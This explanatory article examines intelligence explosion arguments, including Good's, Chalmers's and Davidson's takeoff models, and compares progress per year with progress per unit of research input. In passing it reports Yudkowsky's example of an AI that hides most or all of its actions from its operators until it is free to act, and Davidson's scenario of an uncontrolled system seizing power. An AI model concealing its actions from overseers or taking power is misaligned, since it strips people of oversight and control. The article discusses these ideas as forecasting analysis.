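# Intelligence explosion: how AI that speeds up AI research changes the pace of progress in years and per unit of input

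## What an intelligence explosion is and what AI progress is made of

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical surge in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI does much of the research that produces better AI. The idea dates from the 1960s. Today AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and the leading companies aim to automate the rest of their research and development (R&D).

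Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the mechanism as a feedback loop. AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge a company's effective research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems. Software improvements feed back fastest because a company can use a better model for its own research almost as soon as the model exists, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A surge driven by software improvements alone, on a fixed stock of chips, is called a software intelligence explosion.

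Such a loop can run for a long time without causing an intelligence explosion. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes, and the original argument for an explosion leaves out both factors.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good set out that argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and he expected one by 2000. One step at a time, his reasoning runs as follows:

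1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine surpasses people at design too.
3. People designed this machine. Since it can design better machines than people can, it can design one better than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same in turn, and so can every machine after that.
5. Machine intelligence therefore leaves human intelligence far behind.

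Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument as a formal induction in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts from the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator by some margin. If every such machine can build another that is more intelligent than it by the same margin, and nothing, such as a disaster or a decision to hold back, stops the machines from using that ability, then enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. Chalmers defines this as an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

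The argument for an explosion depends on the margin of improvement staying the same size. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it might fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, with the gain continuing to halve. Even if this went on forever, the machines would end up only about 21% above their starting point. There would be no explosion, even though every machine had designed a better one, as Good supposed.

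The other gap in Good's argument is how long each design project takes. Suppose the proportionality thesis holds and every machine is 10% better than its designer. If each project takes two years, ten generations take 20 years, and the machines improve at a constant compound rate. If the first project takes two years and each later one takes 50% longer than the one before, because the remaining problems are harder, ten generations take about 227 years. If each instead takes half as long as the one before, they take just under four. All three cases satisfy Good's premises, but an explosion in any ordinary sense requires each machine to design its successor faster than it was designed itself, which the premises don't guarantee.

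Chalmers's formal conclusion has no date. To add "soon after", he uses a separate premise, that the machines will run on much faster hardware than people do. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, described the halving schedule in 1985, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put it in compact form in 1996: if computing speed doubles every two years of research work, and the researchers run on computers, then the doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it and Good's intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

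In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a simulated society running on a computer that keeps getting faster. The inhabitants notice nothing, because their surroundings speed up along with their thoughts, and nobody becomes any cleverer. The difference between speed and intelligence matters less for AI research than it might seem, because a laboratory gains from faster researchers as well as from better ones. But a researcher who thinks twice as fast still waits just as long for an experiment to finish.

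Chalmers thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion holds even if intelligence is not a single thing that a machine can have more of. It needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and another that people care about and that rises along with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same division, between "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms and "broad" ones that matter for the rest of the economy. In its model, the narrow capabilities can accelerate while the broad ones do not. It is therefore uncertain how much of what people want or fear from AI would follow from an explosion in AI research skill.

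### The inputs

The loop's first input is the work of researchers and engineers, who think of changes, write the code and judge the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

Another input is computing power, or compute, which has three uses. Training compute makes the finished model. Experimental compute tests research ideas, mostly by training models that are never released. Inference compute runs models after training, including models that work as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report one estimate that only about 10% of the R&D compute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went into final training runs in 2024. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that never directly shaped a released product. The most useful figure would be how much the companies spend on running AI as a researcher,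 but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it.

The remaining input is data, which consists of text from the internet, demonstrations by experts and, increasingly, the models' own attempts at problems where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input, while Chan and colleagues count better data among the advances in software. The choice matters because the more past progress one credits to data, the less is left to credit to better algorithms.

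With these inputs, a laboratory can get a better model either by using more training compute with its existing methods or by improving its software to get more out of the same compute.

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures progress along the software route. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when the same capability takes half the compute. Effective compute is A multiplied by the training compute used.

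Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 units of training compute, and A is set to 1 for the methods it uses. Effective compute is 100. A year later, its researchers can reach the same capability with 50 units, so A is 2. If they train a new model on 100 units, effective compute is 200, and the model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods on 200 units. If the lab has also tripled its training compute to 300 units, effective compute is 600. That is a sixfold increase, with a factor of three from hardware and a factor of two from software.

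Software gains have been large. Cunningham and colleagues track how long it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Two complications come with A. The first is that software can improve by making models cheaper to run without making them more capable. Halving the cost of running a model gives a laboratory twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, while halving the cost of training one gives it better researchers, though perhaps no more of them. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to weigh these two kinds of gain in a single number.

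The multiplication is also questionable because it assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that progress has been faster for large training runs, at about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier against 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of A and training compute. If training compute is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips. They don't think reality quite follows this formula. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were paid to improve large runs. Still, effective compute is a more reliable measure of past progress, when chips and algorithms grew together, than of progress in a future where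 software improves quickly on a fixed stock of chips.

### Measuring the output

Outsiders cannot observe A inside a company, so much of the evidence on progress comes from what finished models can do. Two measures dominate.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with 50% probability. To measure it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A horizon of five hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours. METR (2026), the independent evaluator behind the measure, has tried to correct the common misreading that such a model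 can work alone for five hours.

The weakness of this measure is that multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty. The formula predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal, and the predicted score rises towards 100% along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Another number for each benchmark sets how steep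 its curve is. The paper fits all these numbers to 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, two models can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

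Its weakness is that capability is not really one number, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, so the size of a "point" depends partly on the shape of curve they chose.

AI progress is also making both measures harder to use. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

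### Five things that people call by one name

Much disagreement about an intelligence explosion comes from people using the same words for different events. Five of them need separate names.

| Notion | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI contributes to the making of better AI |
| Full automation of AI research | AI does all the research work that people used to do |
| One-off speed-up | Progress moves to a higher rate and stays there |
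| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to keep progress speeding up, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs |
| Growth to infinity in finite time | Capability passes every finite level before some fixed date |

"Recursive self-improvement" has the most varied meanings of these terms. Cunningham and colleagues found that some writers use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, others only for a technology that has fully automated the process, and others for any feedback loop that accelerates. They set the phrase aside and work with self-sustaining acceleration, for which they have an exact test. Acceleration is self-sustaining if, with outside inputs held fixed, A grows by a larger percentage per year when A is high than when it is low.

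Their definition of automation differs slightly from the event in the table. AI research is *automatable* once AI alone can make improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people after that because of regulation or because they are slow to change. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, though writers since Good have often assumed it does. Progress at an all-AI laboratory would still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its AI workforce.

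Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity in finite time. Hutter calls that an "intelligence singularity" and uses "explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely still, for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They consider literal infinity impossible because people or machines must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

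The looser sense is more useful, because whether progress reaches infinity can depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter shows this with chess. Suppose a program improves smoothly until it plays perfectly, which counts as a score of 1. If the same program is instead scored as 1 divided by its remaining distance from perfection, its score goes to infinity as it becomes perfect, even though its last few improvements were no larger than the others. The looser sense is vague, however, and Chan and colleagues concede that they have no precise way to tell when an explosion has begun.

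Some familiar cases help to distinguish the five. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run, and programmers routinely use a compiler to build its next version. This is recursive self-improvement in the sense that covers any technology, although a compiler contains no AI. An optimising compiler runs faster after it is compiled with itself, but repeating the process changes nothing because the second pass applies the same techniques to the same code. Programmers have to come up with each new technique, and a faster compiler helps them only a little because they spend most of their time on things other than waiting for it.

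Chip-design software is harder to distinguish from an intelligence explosion. Better chips run better design tools, some of which now use AI, and those tools help engineers design better chips. This has gone on for decades, and chips have improved exponentially, but the industry kept up its pace only by steadily adding research effort from outside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues put semiconductors among the fields where the self-sustaining condition clearly fails. According to Chan and colleagues, AI research may differ in how much of the work the technology could take over.

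The last case is a laboratory that becomes twice as fast and stays there. A doubled every year before the laboratory adopted AI tools, and now doubles every six months. After three years at the new pace, A has risen 64-fold instead of 8-fold, and the gap keeps widening. This is a one-off speed-up because the growth rate changed only once, though it looks explosive from outside. With staff and chips fixed, the new pace lasts only if the growing help from AI exactly cancels the growing difficulty of the remaining ideas. It is more likely that the pace gradually rises or falls, or that the company keeps buying chips.

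The definitions also don't fully match. The doubled laboratory turns two years of progress into one, which nobody would call an explosion. But a one-off jump to twenty times the old pace would turn four years of progress into about ten weeks, which fits the wording of Chan and colleagues even if the pace never rose again. They also say in a note that a software-driven explosion in their sense requires self-sustaining acceleration, so their two statements are consistent only if the jump itself counts as a short spell of it. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such spells, which they call growth spurts. In a growth spurt, the condition holds until AI has sped up the parts of research it is good at and the other parts limit the pace. Self-sustaining acceleration can also be too slow to compress years of progress into months, as it would be if the growth rate rose by only 1% a decade on fixed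 inputs.

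## Progress per year and progress per unit of input

People who call AI progress fast usually mean fast per year. But the capability of successive AI models can also be plotted against physical compute (the number of operations used to train each model), effective compute, or cumulative research effort (all the work done so far on finding better methods). The curve through the same models and scores may rise gently on one of these charts and almost vertically on another.

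The choice between measuring progress per year and per unit of input matters because AI labour changes how much research effort goes in each year, but does not necessarily change how much progress a given amount of effort produces.

### One curve, two calendars

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency requires 1.5 times as much research effort as the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The first doubling takes a laboratory's whole staff one year. If the staff never grows, the second takes 1.5 years and the third takes 2.25.

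Suppose the staff are replaced with AI researchers that run on a fixed stock of chips and at first do the same amount of work per year. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The second doubling needs 1.5 times the work, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes 0.75 years. The third needs 2.25 times the work and has four times the researchers, so it takes 0.56 years. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the infinite series sums to 1/(1 − 0.75), or four years.

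In the table, one unit of effort is what the original workforce does in a year.

| Efficiency (start = 1) | Cumulative effort | Years elapsed, fixed workforce | Years elapsed, growing AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 2.31 |
| 16 | 8.13 | 8.13 | 2.73 |
| 32 | 13.19 | 13.19 | 3.05 |
| 1,024 | 113.3 | 113.3 | 3.77 |

The first two columns hold for both laboratories, so both follow the same curve on a chart of efficiency against effort. Each doubling takes more effort than the last. However, one laboratory needs more than a century to complete ten doublings, while the other needs less than four years.

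The example adapts one from *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which measures research effort in papers. In their version, a single AI that can do every research task writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers and the next takes three. The first doubling therefore takes two months instead of a year, and the whole series takes eight months. To show the opposite outcome, which they call a fizzle, Eth and Davidson make each doubling take three times as many papers as the last. The AI workforce still doubles each time, but the doublings now take 2, 3 and 4.5 months.

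In that fizzle, as in the laboratory with the fixed human staff, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. Someone who knew only the dates of the doublings could not tell whether a laboratory had no help from AI and moderately harder problems, or a great deal of help and much harder problems. They would also need to know how much work went into each doubling.

The ratio of three quarters is close to one that Chan and colleagues calculate from published estimates of how quickly AI research gets harder. They find that under full automation each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. Researchers know the parameters in the formula only roughly, and the formula ignores any shortage of compute or data.

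The example also assumes that a doubling takes the same number of researcher-years however many researchers work at once. Chan and colleagues point out that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work and that some valuable research is hard to divide. A thousand AI researchers might then need more researcher-years than ten people would for the same doubling, and the two histories would no longer coincide. Counting only the useful part of the work would make them coincide again, but only by definition.

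### Is progress always smooth in its inputs?

AI progress that looks abrupt in years can still be smooth per unit of input, as in the example. Whether this is true in other cases depends on which input is measured and on the source of the progress.

In a software intelligence explosion on fixed chips, progress is smooth when plotted against research effort, as in the table. It is close to vertical when plotted against the compute used to train each model, because efficiency rises a thousandfold while the size of the training run stays the same. Progress plotted against all the compute the laboratory has used since the start would have the same shape as progress over calendar time, because a fixed stock of chips adds the same amount of compute every day. Eth and Davidson stress that their argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, only ordinary software improvements that feed back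 into research. They do assume that software improves continuously, whereas real improvements would come in small steps.

A surge in spending could be mistaken for the start of an intelligence explosion if progress is measured only per year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, guessed that once investors and companies grasped AI's economic potential, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run could grow about threefold a year. That would make the largest run ten times bigger in roughly two years, even if no AI did any research. Capability would rise quickly per year but at its usual rate per unit of physical compute. It would rise sharply per unit of research effort, since the methods would hardly have changed. The surge involves no feedback loop and ends when the share reaches a ceiling. Davidson thought in 2023 that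 the share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that this room would shrink to one or two by 2030.

A new method can make the claim false. If a small team, in a few weeks and on the chips it already has, finds a training method worth a hundredfold increase in compute, capability jumps relative to calendar time, physical compute and research effort. It also jumps relative to effective compute, though less obviously. The new model sits on the old curve, exactly where the old methods would have put a model with a hundred times the training compute, but there are no models on the stretch of curve just before it. A method that works well only at large scale could produce such a jump after years of small experiments with unremarkable results.

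In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson put the chance of a substantial discontinuity around the human level at about 6%. By a substantial discontinuity, he meant a single jump in AI equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. He called the figure tentative, and it wasn't the focus of his research.

Researchers calculate the gain in efficiency by estimating how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new model's capability, then dividing by the compute the new model actually used. In the example, the gain is 100. Multiplying the new model's compute by the gain always puts the model back on the old curve, whatever the size of the gain, so its place there is no evidence of smooth progress.

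Some claims in this area could turn out to be false. One is that efficiency rises smoothly as research effort accumulates, which the hundredfold method would refute. Another is that a single number for efficiency works across tasks and model sizes. A third is that the old methods would have reached the new capability with enough compute. If no amount would have been enough, the division has no answer and the model can't be placed on the effective-compute axis.

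Eth and Davidson's unit of software progress has a similar built-in result. An improvement in capability counts as a doubling of software if it raises the output of AI researchers by as much as running twice as many copies would. They fairly describe this as just a choice of units, but it means each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce by definition. All the uncertainty is then about how much effort a doubling takes. They also admit that the unit is less clear before AI can fully automate research, and all the existing data come from that period.

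### Slow, fast, continuous and abrupt

Researchers have debated for years how sudden the rise of advanced AI would be, a question they call takeoff speed. The research group AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI going from having little influence in the world to having overwhelming influence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs only by how much calendar time they take: a slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

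Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The test compares successive doublings and sets no minimum length for the whole process. Economic growth has nearly always passed an equivalent test, so the condition is less demanding than it may sound. According to AI Impacts, the only exceptions were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, once between 10,000 and 4000 BC. In Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, which tabulates the doublings of world output since 5000 BC, even the industrial revolution never cut the doubling time by as much as a factor of three from one doubling to the next.

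If Christiano's test is applied to algorithmic efficiency instead of the economy, the laboratory with the growing AI workforce counts as a slow takeoff, even though its efficiency is heading for infinity in year four. Each doubling takes only a quarter less time than the one before, so efficiency completes a doubling that takes a year long before it first doubles within three months.

Christiano argues for a slow takeoff. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, he says, someone will build a somewhat worse one, because that is easier. The worse one will affect the world almost as much, so growth should speed up visibly before the most powerful systems arrive. He thinks this pattern fits the history of technology well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

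Yudkowsky rejects the second step because two nearly identical designs can have very different effects. A nuclear pile just short of a self-sustaining reaction is almost the same as one just past it. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have never built anything like a power station. He expects such thresholds in AI too. A system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well and wait, while one that can hide everything is free to act, and the technical difference between them might be small. He grants that people will always be able to look back and find *some* quantity that changed smoothly, but he doesn't think it will have helped them predict what was coming.

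Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about chimpanzees. Christiano argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a sudden leap in those abilities was a side effect. He expects steadier progress in AI because companies will be trying to make it useful at every stage, and progress tends to be steadier on things people are trying to improve. Yudkowsky replies that the leap still shows that a small change to a brain's design can open up a huge range of skills at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Neither argument is decisive, since each draws on a single case that differs from AI development in many ways.

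Christiano and Yudkowsky both accept that some inputs may well change gradually. They disagree about how inputs turn into abilities, and abilities into effects on the world. Events since 2018 support one of Christiano's points, that imperfect AI systems can be very useful. AI systems now write most of the leading companies' code, though according to Chan and colleagues they still fail at some tasks an experienced researcher can do. This doesn't test Yudkowsky's view, because the thresholds he has in mind are at higher levels of ability.

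### Davidson's conversion of compute into years

Davidson's 2023 framework is the most explicit attempt to separate progress per year from progress per unit of input. He asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and organisations could adjust to it within a year. He first estimates how much more effective compute the second level of AI requires than the first, and then how quickly the world will achieve that increase.

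His best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude. He supposes that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that one able to do a fifth of them would take 10³². The evidence is thin and points in different directions:

- The training run for the language model GPT-3 was about 300 times bigger than the one for GPT-2. Davidson guesses that the gap amounts to two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.
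- People with brains 10% bigger score about five IQ points higher on average. Extending that relationship far beyond the data, he gets a gap of about two orders of magnitude.
- Computers often beat people at some tasks long before they are any good at others, which would let a limited AI do a fifth of the work early and widen the gap.

He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

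To estimate the speed, he splits effective compute into three factors: software quality, computation per dollar, and dollars spent on the largest training run. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add. With rising human investment and no help from AI, he estimates that effective compute would grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest run could no longer use a growing share of the world's chips. At an average of about 0.5 a year, the four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

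A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks stretches this to about 12 years. When Davidson lets AI take over a growing share of research and other work, the same distance takes about five years. He then ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. The median fell to three years, partly because many of these runs had a shorter distance to cover. In the middle 80% of runs, takeoff lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

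The distance is four orders of magnitude in both cases, so the results of 12 and 5 years differ only because the inputs grow at different rates. A forecaster who fully accepted Davidson's estimate of the distance could still be wrong about the date by about seven years.

The framework also implies that, for a given difficulty of reaching full automation, a shorter takeoff means full automation arrives *later*. This is because in a longer takeoff, AI that can speed up research appears earlier and has more time to help. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter delays its end by about three years.

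In the companion post, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that takeoff would last under a year even if progress were entirely continuous. The writer Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope could be continuous and still terrifying. He had previously called such scenarios "slow takeoff" but now considers the term a misnomer.

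Davidson, however, assumes continuity rather than deriving it. In his model, AI capabilities improve smoothly with research on algorithms, and all algorithmic progress counts as an increase in effective compute. He supposes that some amount of compute would have been enough to reach full automation with 2020 methods, so the model leaves out entirely new approaches to AI. He adjusted his personal forecast by eye to allow for discontinuities. His calculation therefore can't show whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right, but it does undermine the inference that progress without sudden jumps would leave plenty of time.

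Some of his inputs are also out of date. He deliberately assumed that the efficiency of the relevant algorithms doubled only every 2.5 years, and noted that a faster rate would shorten takeoff. The 2.5-fold annual gain that Cunningham and colleagues report means a doubling about every nine months. Nobody can measure the other crucial input, the total training requirement. When he lowered it from 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, his probability of a takeoff lasting under a year rose from about 25% to about 40%.

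All these figures concern what AI *could* do. Davidson calls growth in this the "capabilities takeoff" and distinguishes it from the "impact takeoff", the growth of AI's actual effects. In the companion post he expects perhaps three years between the 20% and 100% levels of capability. If the systems do what people want, he expects about ten years between companies actually using AI for 20% of economic tasks and using it for more than 95%. Regulation, caution and workers' resistance would slow adoption. But impact could grow far more suddenly than capability if regulation kept AI out of the economy until a system beyond human control seized power.

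Economic output is a poor measure of AI progress. Davidson notes that it lags behind AI capability and that a lack of physical equipment can hold it back. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might raise world output by much less than a factor of two, because more thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house.

### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

If the inhabitants of Hutter's simulated society can observe the physical world, they see it slow down as their computer speeds up. People outside appear slower to them, but no less clever. If the computer's speed grew without limit in a finite amount of outside time, the inhabitants could live through an endless future while the outside world appeared to stop.

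Suppose the laboratory with the AI workforce keeps the same number of AI researchers, and each one runs twice as fast after every doubling of efficiency. In the researchers' own time, the doublings take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years, so research seems to them to get steadily harder, as it did to the fixed human staff. People outside see the same doublings speed up, taking 1, 0.75 and 0.56 years. If the laboratory instead uses the extra capacity to run more researchers at the original speed, the researchers' own time matches calendar time and they see the acceleration too.

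Hutter describes two cases that differ in what outside observers could follow. In the first, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. For a while, observers could record what the machines were doing and study it in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Later, their recording equipment would fail to keep up, and they could measure only crude statistical properties. He adds that a society with good reason to compress its information would produce signals that look like random noise to anyone without the key. In the second case, more and more matter turns into computers of ordinary efficiency. Observers would easily notice this, because they would soon be competing with the machines for resources.

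Slowing down a recording of the machines also helps to separate speed from intelligence. A patient observer with a complete recording could in principle follow everything the machines did if they were only faster than people, but slowing it down would not be enough if they were more intelligent. Hutter thinks the recording would remain intelligible if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already close to it, though he doubts that we are.

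Thinking faster is not always an advantage. A thinker who speeds up while the surroundings stay the same has more time to reflect on each observation but receives less new information per hour of thought. Hutter expects the extra speed to improve decisions on balance, up to some limit. AI researchers who outpaced their experiments would spend a long time analyzing very little data.

Hutter also wrote that an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power seemed implausible to him, even with better algorithms, which puts him at odds with Eth and Davidson. He reasoned that a fixed amount of computation per individual limits each individual's intelligence. That is true, but the limit can be very high, and he doesn't estimate it. In 2012 he also could not have known how much efficiency later researchers would gain from software alone.

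### Why the choice of axis matters in practice

A forecaster who extends a trend in calendar time assumes that inputs will keep growing as they have. This works well until something changes how fast they grow, such as a shortage of chips or a sudden abundance of AI labour. Forecasting progress per unit of input avoids that assumption, but it requires forecasting the inputs as well and knowing what each one contributed in the past. Chan and colleagues warn that because compute and software grew together, some of the gains credited to software may have come from rising compute, which would make forecasts for a fixed stock of chips too optimistic.

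Rules based on compute have a related weakness. Eth and Davidson note that most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, for example by requiring safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Such a rule would catch a spending surge, because bigger training runs use more compute, but it would miss a software explosion. If the limit is 100 units of compute, then after five doublings of efficiency a developer can train an equally capable model on about three units. Those doublings take 13 years at the laboratory with the fixed workforce, which gives lawmakers time to revise the limit, but only three years at the one with the growing AI workforce.

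Lawmakers could instead write the rule in terms of effective compute, but they would need to know each company's algorithmic efficiency, which outsiders can't observe. Eth and Davidson suggest monitoring the companies' research progress and testing the most powerful systems they use internally. This would also guard better against a sudden new method, provided the tests happen before the company starts using the system.

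Legislatures, courts and safety researchers all work in calendar time. According to Davidson's full report, a short takeoff gives them less time to respond to early evidence of danger and to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. Davidson adds that the technology has less time to spread, so a single company or country is more likely to gain a decisive lead. Chan and colleagues observe that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

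Suppose a regulator starts work when efficiency has quadrupled and needs two years to bring a rule into force. By the time the rule applies, efficiency has not quite doubled again at the laboratory with the fixed staff, but it has doubled more than seven times at the laboratory run by AI researchers.

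## How AI labour adds to AI research

The AI workforce in the last section's example could do every part of the research, so its output grew in proportion to its size. AI systems in 2026 can do only some parts, so how much they add depends more on how much of the work people still have to do than on how many systems a company can run.

### How many AI researchers could a company run?

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. To convert tokens into researchers, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models generated an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They treat this as one researcher-day. The AI workforce is then

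10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or about 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which counts workers only on tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues apply it to an AI that doesn't exist yet, one as good at AI research as top human experts, and assume that it would need no more compute to run than today's models. If a day of expert-level work took 100 times as much compute, the same chips would support 200,000 researchers. The estimate also puts all of OpenAI's inference compute into research, which would leave nothing for customers. If research also got only a tenth of that compute, the number would fall to 20,000, which is a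 thousandth of the original estimate but still a very large research staff.

The AI workforce could also grow quickly. Chan and colleagues expect that after full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply it 100-fold within months or years, whereas the US researcher population took seven decades to grow that much. They cite evidence that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. But part of that fall came from cheaper hardware, which doesn't let a fixed stock of chips run more AI workers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that removes the effect of hardware and finds an efficiency gain of about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, 100-fold growth would take almost four years.

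These figures are headcounts, and it isn't obvious that many weak researchers can replace one strong one. Tadepalli points out that the standard economic model of research adds up all research labour into one number. The model therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

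Whether having many AI researchers helps depends on the problem. Suppose a weak researcher has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and anyone can easily check a solution. Then 500 independent attempts will almost certainly produce one. But if the chance is zero, or if all 500 researchers are copies of one model and make the same mistake, the extra attempts add nothing. They also add little if nobody can tell which of the 500 answers is right. Even capable researchers may be hard to use in large numbers. The economist Phil Trammell argues, in a report summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that progress may depend on how well a company can divide, coordinate and recombine the work of millions of virtual researchers.

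Chan and colleagues note that if a crowd of mediocre researchers can't replace a genius, then making AI researchers better helps more than you would expect from counting them. So the difficulty of replacing talent with numbers is only partly a reason to expect slower progress.

### When AI can do only part of the work

Suppose coding takes up half of a research team's hours, and AI makes it instant. The team can then spend all its time on the other half of the work and finish twice as many projects. That is the most it can gain from faster coding alone. If AI makes coding only ten times faster, a project that took 100 hours takes 55, so the team still gets most of the possible gain. To make the team ten times as productive, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the hours a project takes, and to make it a hundred times as productive, 99%.

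The limit of two assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. But a team that could produce code without effort would use more of it. It might build and test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the proportions are fixed. When it is between zero and one, the tasks are complements, so more of one can partly make up for a shortage of another but can never replace it. When it is above one, a team could do without some tasks.

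For complements, Tadepalli derives research output R from the number of human researchers L, the AI workforce X (measured in human equivalents) and the share α of tasks that AI can do:

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Because σ is below one, the exponent on X is negative, and the term containing X vanishes as the AI workforce grows without limit. What remains is a ceiling set by people:

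L ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

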